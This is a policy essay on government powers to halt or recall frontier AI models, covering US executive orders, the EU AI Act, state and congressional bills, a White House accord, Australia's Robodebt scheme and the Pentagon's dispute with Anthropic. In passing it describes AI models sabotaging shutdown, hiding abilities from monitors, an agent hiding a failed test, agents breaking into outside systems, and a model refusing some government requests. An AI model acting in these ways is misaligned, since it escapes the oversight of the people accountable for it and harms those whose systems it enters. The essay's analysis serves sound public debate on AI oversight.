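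### Review before release in the United States

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity earlier in June that set up a voluntary programme giving the government access to models before their release. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that the order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. According to NDTV, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned the president that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.

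*What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that the order had in practice created a compulsory system of prior approval. It cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the news that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's main version, was a condition on release. It was less disruptive than the order against Anthropic because OpenAI did not have to withdraw the model from existing customers. But the government made its request within two weeks of the action against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse. A company in that position also can't easily appeal, because there may be no formal decision to challenge.

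Conner (2026) reported on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders therefore did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing could prevent Britain's AISI from testing an American model before release.

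The arrangement was still in place in December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The United States thus had a form of prior approval, but Congress had not set standards or deadlines for it or provided a right of appeal.

### What the European Commission can order

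The European Union has a clearer legal basis for recalling a model. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A typical case against a dangerous model could go through four stages:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
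3. The Commission may discuss the problem with the company. If the company offers to fix it, the Commission can make that promise binding.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to obey the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding what the Act calls a "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while a recall also affects people who already have it, for example by disabling it. The Commission can fine a company that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion.

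A company normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision. It must obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision. In principle, this is a better appeal than Anthropic had in June.

Under the Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold for the strictest rules, but it doesn't need approval to release the model. Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to act, and a case that went through all four stages could easily take months. That might be fast enough for a model that slowly worsens its users' mental health, but an agent spreading malicious code could do most of its damage in that time.

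The Commission does not appear to have used its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the first four months. Companies may sometimes make changes because the Commission could order them to, and outsiders might not hear about it. Until the Commission completes a case, nobody can say how quickly it would act or how a court would treat its decision.

### State laws

American states have not gone as far. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these duties lets a state official block a model's release. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but a developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents can release a model even if the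 state considers it too dangerous.

California's SB 1047, an earlier, stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court to stop them. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on dangerous releases in the RAISE Act, but later amendments removed it.

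A state attorney general could still sue under general consumer-protection law and ask for a court order. That would be slow, and the state would have to show that the company had broken some other rule.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) predict in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may tighten their laws before Congress passes one. Their prediction follows elections in which Democrats increased their governorships to 30 and took full control of six more states. A provider can't easily withdraw a model from California alone, since users travel and may hide their location, so it might have to either obey one state's law everywhere or fight that state in court.

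### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give the Commerce Department a new regulator to evaluate frontier models and the power to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues give the fullest comparison. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic has also proposed a bill.

| Proposal | When the government could act | Who would decide | What they could do |
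|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | If a model seems unacceptably dangerous, before internal or public use; also in an emergency | The Commerce Secretary | Block or halt the model |
| MONITOR Act | Before every release of an advanced model | The new regulator in Commerce | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act | If a model is dangerous | The Commerce Department | Suspend development or use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | The Homeland Security Secretary | Restrict the model or shut it down |
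| Anthropic's draft | If there is an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large losses | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspend the model |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states could build on, with fines for violations and "targeted emergency authority". The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public use and also before internal use, which many other rules don't cover.

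The bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three Commerce bills would let the government cap how fast a company's models improve and set a minimum amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, whereas OpenAI went from the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to the release of GPT-6 Astra in about ten weeks. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to order emergency halts, but for more than a year officials might have to use it without the evaluators and standards that should inform those decisions.

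Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest of these proposals to a full licensing system. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have independent organisations, rather than government staff, test the models.

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a version that would have stopped states from adding certain new duties. Limits on state law had been the main complaint about the longer draft it grew out of. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's revised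 outline would keep state laws that are more protective. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would apply only to systems developed with computing power that cost more than $100 million. Each company would have to be able to stop its model, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. The Homeland Security Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model or switching customers to an earlier version.

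The secretary could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
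- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed, which the government would then check.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary could refuse without giving a reason, and not replying within five days would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

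The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay for a while if the model brought in enough money. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry the company more.

The bill's trigger is too narrow in some ways. It would probably not have covered the June jailbreak, because the attack officials feared hadn't happened. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so it might not count either. The government could argue that a break-in at another company is no longer a test, but a court might disagree. A new company whose first model spread quickly would also be exempt until the following year, unless the secretary used the power under the bill to change the definitions.

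The trigger is too broad in other ways. A coding agent that hid a failed test from the software monitoring it could meet the third definition without harming anyone. The secretary's order would still have to be proportionate, so a shutdown would be hard to justify. But the bill would be clearer if it distinguished minor from serious deception, and if it let the secretary act on strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

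In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supporters of the bill argue that reliable brakes would help American companies sell AI for riskier uses because customers would trust it more. This is plausible for AI agents in hospitals and banks.

### Anthropic's draft, and the chances of a law

Anthropic's bill takes the opposite approach from a licensing system. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. No other part of the government could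 suspend a model.

Under these rules, officials who wanted to stop Fable 5 in June would have had to convince a judge that the jailbreak could soon cause damage on that scale; a letter would not have been enough. This would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but the threshold is hard to meet when the danger comes from behaviour that nobody can predict well. A company that has just received a government order is also not neutral about how hard such orders should be to obtain. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

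At the other extreme, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Having Congress vote on each large company would invite lobbying and political revenge, so a specialist agency would be better suited to make these decisions.

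None of these proposals was law in early December. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wanted to pass it before the current Congress ended in January. Bills that haven't passed by then have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain because the government is divided. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or every Democrat plus about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

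### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September relies on the companies to control themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI.

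The companies and officials set dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should have announced how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should meet minimum standards for these controls. The companies also said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

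The accord gives no official the power to stop a model, and a company without an auditor on 1 January faces no legal penalty. An auditor could find a problem the company had missed, and a board committee could order a delay. But the auditor works for the company it audits, and if it reports a serious danger and the board disagrees, the board can still release the model.

Each signatory knows, however, that the government shut down Anthropic's models in June after failing to persuade the company to wait, so signatories may take even a voluntary deadline seriously. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. Binding rules would give the public a firmer safeguard than a company's fear of angering the president, and companies would have a clearer idea of what they had to do.

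### Preventing arbitrary orders

An official who can shut down a model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival. The June case raises this concern even if the officials acted in good faith, because no outsider could check their reasons. Secret standards also hurt companies that want to comply, because they can't prepare for a test they haven't seen.

Published thresholds and written reasons would remove much of this danger. An order should also expire unless a judge or independent panel renews it, as with the short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Officials could give secret evidence to the judge without publishing it. Under such rules, the government could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to defend its decision within days.

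Asking a judge first can be quick, because American judges can issue a temporary order within hours without hearing the other side. These orders normally expire within 14 days. Anthropic's draft could therefore work in an emergency if it had a lower threshold. An agency should still be able to act alone when even a few hours matter, as long as it goes to court immediately afterwards.

Clear rules would also help the government defend its decisions. The US Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so export-control law may be a weak legal basis for a general licensing system. Requiring approval before release also raises a free-speech question, because American courts have treated some computer code as speech. Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to a model's weights. In a 1965 film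 censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed officials to review films before they were shown only if the officials decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and got a prompt court ruling. An AI licensing law that met similar conditions would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

### Expertise and regulatory capture

An agency may lack the staff to use its powers well. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests weren't finished by the deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement would matter only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up.

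Suppose five developers each release six new versions a year, and a government team needs six weeks to test one. Each team can test about eight versions a year, so an agency with two teams would test 16 of the 30. If a missed deadline counted as approval, the other 14 would reach the market untested. If it counted as refusal, the agency would have a growing queue of models that might be safe. To keep up, the agency would need four teams, or a rule for deciding which versions had changed too little to need a full test.

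More staff would not remove all the uncertainty. AISI, one of the world's most experienced testers, still misjudged when a model would break into its hardest simulated network. But a regulator can notice that a model's safeguards fail, or that its developer has no working plan for withdrawing it, without predicting everything the model will do. In June the government apparently acted on another company's report, which is a reason to give the government its own testers.

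Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it regulates. Companies can offer its staff better-paid jobs, supply most of its information and lobby for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. OpenAI's support doesn't make licensing wrong, but it is a reason to set thresholds high enough that a university or small company doesn't need a licence for a modest model. The AI Kill Switch Act does this with a revenue threshold and an exemption for purely academic and non-commercial use.

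Private evaluators can be captured too. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that reported serious problems might still lose next year's contract. Regulators could weaken the incentive to be lenient by choosing the evaluator for each model and collecting the fees themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

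Government testing carries risks if the agency comes to rely on the company it is testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would need their own budget, a limit on how long they stayed at one company, and a ban on taking a job there soon afterwards.

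### Orders across borders

A government can order a provider to stop offering a model to its residents, and can fine the provider if it has offices or income in the country. Governments have similar power over their own airspace. After the second 737 MAX crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, without needing American permission.

The order may also affect people who have no say in it. When the US government acted against Fable 5, a hospital in Germany would have lost the model as quickly as one in Texas, and it could not have appealed to a German court. Foreign governments may therefore prefer open models that the US government cannot switch off. If the danger is not urgent, a narrower US order that gives foreign customers time to move to another model would reduce this concern.

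An order to withdraw a product from Europe would not cover an agent that a company uses internally in California, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. If such an agent broke into a European server, Europe would have to rely on OpenAI or the US government to stop it. Governments could agree in advance whom to contact, what evidence to send, and how soon the country where the model runs must act or explain why it won't.

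## When a government is the one deploying

Governments also use AI systems themselves, for example to process benefit claims, search intelligence files or plan military operations. A government that does this may have to regulate and investigate its own system, and it can classify evidence of a fault. The people affected often can't go elsewhere. Someone who needs unemployment benefit has only one government to apply to, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks.

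In the first half of 2026 the US government used Anthropic's models, declared the company a security risk, discussed working with it on Mythos, and forced it to withdraw two other models. Officials who regulate a model have a reason to overlook its faults if their own department depends on it, and to exaggerate those faults if they are in a dispute with its maker.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

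Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of a government that took years to stop its own system. The Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010. It began in 2015 as a pilot. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that it relied heavily on a method called income averaging:

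1. The department took a person's income for the whole year from tax records.
2. It divided this income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher and the person couldn't prove it wrong, the department demanded money back.

Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year would put it at $1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above $400, the department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $300 in each of 13 fortnights. It would bill her $3,900, although she owed nothing.

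An expert who wrote a report for the commission explained in The Conversation that averaging effectively assumed steady earnings all year. Many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, least of all students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese noted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

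Robodebt's rule was simple enough that anyone with payslips and a calculator could find the error. The case is therefore evidence about institutions that fail to stop a faulty system, not about unpredictable AI.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on income averaging alone. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Days later, the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful.

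Ministers and senior officials could have ended the scheme at any time in those four and a half years. Staff could have gone back to asking employers for pay records, so ending it required no technical fix. But it meant giving up money the government had already counted on and admitting that it had taken money unlawfully.

Outsiders had less power. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could recommend changes but not order them. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the commission strongly criticised both the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's.

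Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the Robodebt scheme continued even though the lower level of a review tribunal ruled against income averaging many times. Each decision helped only the person who had brought the case. The government did not appeal, so the question never reached the tribunal's higher level, whose published decisions would have been harder to ignore.

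Almost all of the delay in stopping Robodebt was the time it took to decide to stop it. If the government had recovered the money at a steady rate, about two-thirds of it, or roughly $500 million, would have come in after the end of 2016.

Governments can withdraw a faulty system much faster than Australia withdrew Robodebt. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a formula to set grades for school-leavers whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic. The formula lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it four days after publishing the results. Hundreds of thousands of students had received their grades on the same morning and could compare them, and the teachers' grades were ready to use instead. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, got separate letters over several years, and many assumed the mistake was their own.

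A frontier model that assessed benefit claims might make fewer mistakes than Robodebt's income averaging did. But its mistakes could differ from person to person, and no lawyer could point to the faulty step. So officials who wanted to keep using the model could dismiss each complaint as an isolated case for longer than they could with Robodebt.

### American rules for federal agencies

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main rules for how federal agencies use AI. OMB director Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This applies even if a person makes the final decision.

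Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must test the system in conditions similar to actual use and assess its likely effects. If the supplier won't share the code or the model, the agency can test the system by sending it questions and checking the answers. The law firm Hunton lists further duties, including human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they complied. An agency must safely stop using any system that doesn't comply.

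This duty to stop would be a good answer to Robodebt if it didn't have three weaknesses:

- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary. But the officer also has the job of promoting AI within the agency.
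- **Pilots.** Pilots of limited size and length are exempt from the minimum requirements, although the agency should follow them where practicable. The rules give no maximum size. If an agency handles 10 million claims a year, a pilot with 1% of them affects 100,000 people.
- **Enforcement.** OMB can demand documents from an agency, but the rules give the public no new rights. Someone harmed by a system that should have stopped would have to sue under another law.

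A scheme like Robodebt might also fall outside the rules altogether, because a formula that people have fully specified probably doesn't count as AI.

### Exemptions for defence and intelligence

Vought's rules do not cover AI that is part of a national security system, such as one that agencies use for intelligence, weapons or commanding troops. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the requirements for high-impact uses. Other agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies need not, so outsiders can find out more about a chatbot at the tax office than about a model that helps to choose military targets. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also excuses the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from certifying that they use common commercial AI products.

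For weapons, Vought refers agencies to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander has set should stop the attack or request further instructions.

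This stop rule is sensible and shows that the Pentagon had thought about failure long before frontier models existed. But it wrote the directive mainly for weapons. A language model that summarises intelligence for a commander might influence whom he attacks without counting as part of a weapon.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

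The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. If the police later use a military system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. The exemption exists partly because EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security, so each country has to set its own rules for these systems. The European Commission's power to recall a model would be of little use against a system an army ran in secret.

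### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's rule led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

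On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

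Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. A few days later the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but Lin found that the company had no access to a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. She added that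 the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law in that case is broader, and the majority held that it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

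The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

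### What the supplier knows and what the buyer should decide

The Pentagon makes a strong general argument that a company's executives shouldn't be able to decide whether a lawful operation that depends on Claude goes ahead. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, the military can't be sure the system will work when it needs it.

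Some evidence supports this concern. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, and a commander can't run an operation that way.

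Anthropic had trained Claude and studied how it fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A buyer should take such a warning seriously, as an airline would if an engine maker told it not to fly above a certain altitude.

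The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude themselves before using it. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 30,000 trials without a wrong target to conclude that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even then, the error rate in combat could be higher, because an enemy will deliberately create situations the testers did not foresee.

Anthropic's case is weaker on surveillance. Amodei raised a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He may be right, but Congress, not an AI company, has the authority to decide what the law should allow.

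Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's bans on both uses would have restricted the department little in practice. But a department can change its mind, which gives a supplier reason to want the limits in writing and the department reason to refuse them.

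A reasonable contract would require the supplier to disclose every known limit before the sale and let the government decide what to do about it. The supplier could refuse to sell for a use it considered unsafe, but it couldn't withdraw in the middle of an operation. If it refused, the government could buy from someone else, as both courts accept. Blacklisting the supplier goes further and may make the public less safe, because other companies will learn that admitting a weakness can cost them billions of dollars and may keep quiet about the limits that a military buyer most needs to know about.

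### When the developer cannot stop the model

The dispute also showed that a developer keeps little control over a model a government runs on its own systems. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, can't change the model and can't shut it down. Its ban on certain uses was only a promise in a contract. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring software can't intervene.

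Keeping Anthropic out of secret operations protects military secrets and prevents the kind of interference the Pentagon feared. But if Claude makes a dangerous mistake in one of these operations, Anthropic learns of it only if officials choose to report it. Until they do, a hospital using a related model may be exposed to the same fault.

The government is also slow to remove a system that its staff rely on. In March the Pentagon called Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat to national security, yet gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic, by contrast, disabled two models worldwide within hours of the June order. The Pentagon had good reasons not to cut off its staff at once, but a department that needs six months to replace a model cannot stop using it quickly, whatever its contract allows.

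### Who can check a secret system

Four kinds of outsider could check a government's secret use of AI, but none can easily both see a problem early and stop it.

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog | Most of the agency's records, including secret ones | Nothing directly, but it can report and recommend |
| Court | The evidence in a case that somebody has the right to bring | A whole programme, by court order |
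| Congress | What agencies tell its committees, and what it can force them to hand over | A programme, by passing a law or refusing money |
| Independent testers with security clearance | The model itself, if the agency lets them in | Nothing, unless a law makes their approval a condition of use |

An inspector general is best placed to discover that a department is ignoring its own rules. But the defence secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

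Courts have the strongest power to stop a programme, but someone has to bring a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the people suing couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their messages. Anthropic could sue because it knew it had been blacklisted and could pay for lawyers. If an AI system wrongly put someone on a secret watch list, that person might never find out.

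Judges are also reluctant to interfere in wartime. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The court was weighing a company's financial losses and might have decided differently if lives had been at stake.

Members of Congress on the defence and intelligence committees can read secret documents, but they depend heavily on what officials tell them. Hegseth wrote to several committees about Anthropic's designation, as the law required. Lin noted that Hegseth's letters did not describe any less drastic measures he had considered. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Suppliers can report only the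 incidents they can see, so the Pentagon itself would have to report those involving a model like Claude Gov.

Testers with security clearance could find faults before any harm occurs. Congress set up a Pentagon office in 1983 to test major weapons independently of the officials who buy them, and a weapon normally can't enter full production until the office reports on it. A similar rule could work for AI, but the testers would have to be much faster, since companies replace their models every few months. They would also need protection from the department they check. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the weapons-testing office's staff by about half.

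The best arrangement would combine these powers. Testers with security clearances could examine each high-risk system before use and send their results to the department, the inspector general and Congress at the same time. Permission to use the system would expire after, say, a year unless the department showed that it had dealt with the faults. Officials could still keep a weapon's details secret, but they couldn't let a known fault continue by doing nothing, as Australia's government did for almost three years.

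### Do elected governments have a better right to take risks?

An elected government that deploys an unpredictable system can claim a democratic legitimacy that no AI company has, because voters chose it and can remove it. It may also have a duty to take risks that a company should not take, for instance when a hostile country is about to deploy a similar system. If someone has to decide whether the country should accept a small chance of disaster in return for better defences, it should be the government.

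Democratic approval partly answers the complaint that people bear the risk without having a say. When a parliament openly debates an AI system for tax inspections and passes a law to permit it, citizens have had some say, even those who voted against the government.

But a government can have the authority to take a risk without knowing how large it is. Elected ministers knew no more about Claude's failures than Anthropic did, and probably less. Elections also work slowly and reflect the interests of the majority. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running. Its victims made up less than 2% of the population, and most other voters had no reason to think about it. A court case, rather than an election, ended the scheme. Voters did remove the government in 2022, and its successor set up the Royal Commission that August, seven years after the scheme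 began. This eventually produced an honest account of what had gone wrong.

A government's claim to legitimacy is weakest for secret and military systems. Voters can't judge a system that the government hides from them, and a family living near a foreign military target can't vote in that government's elections.
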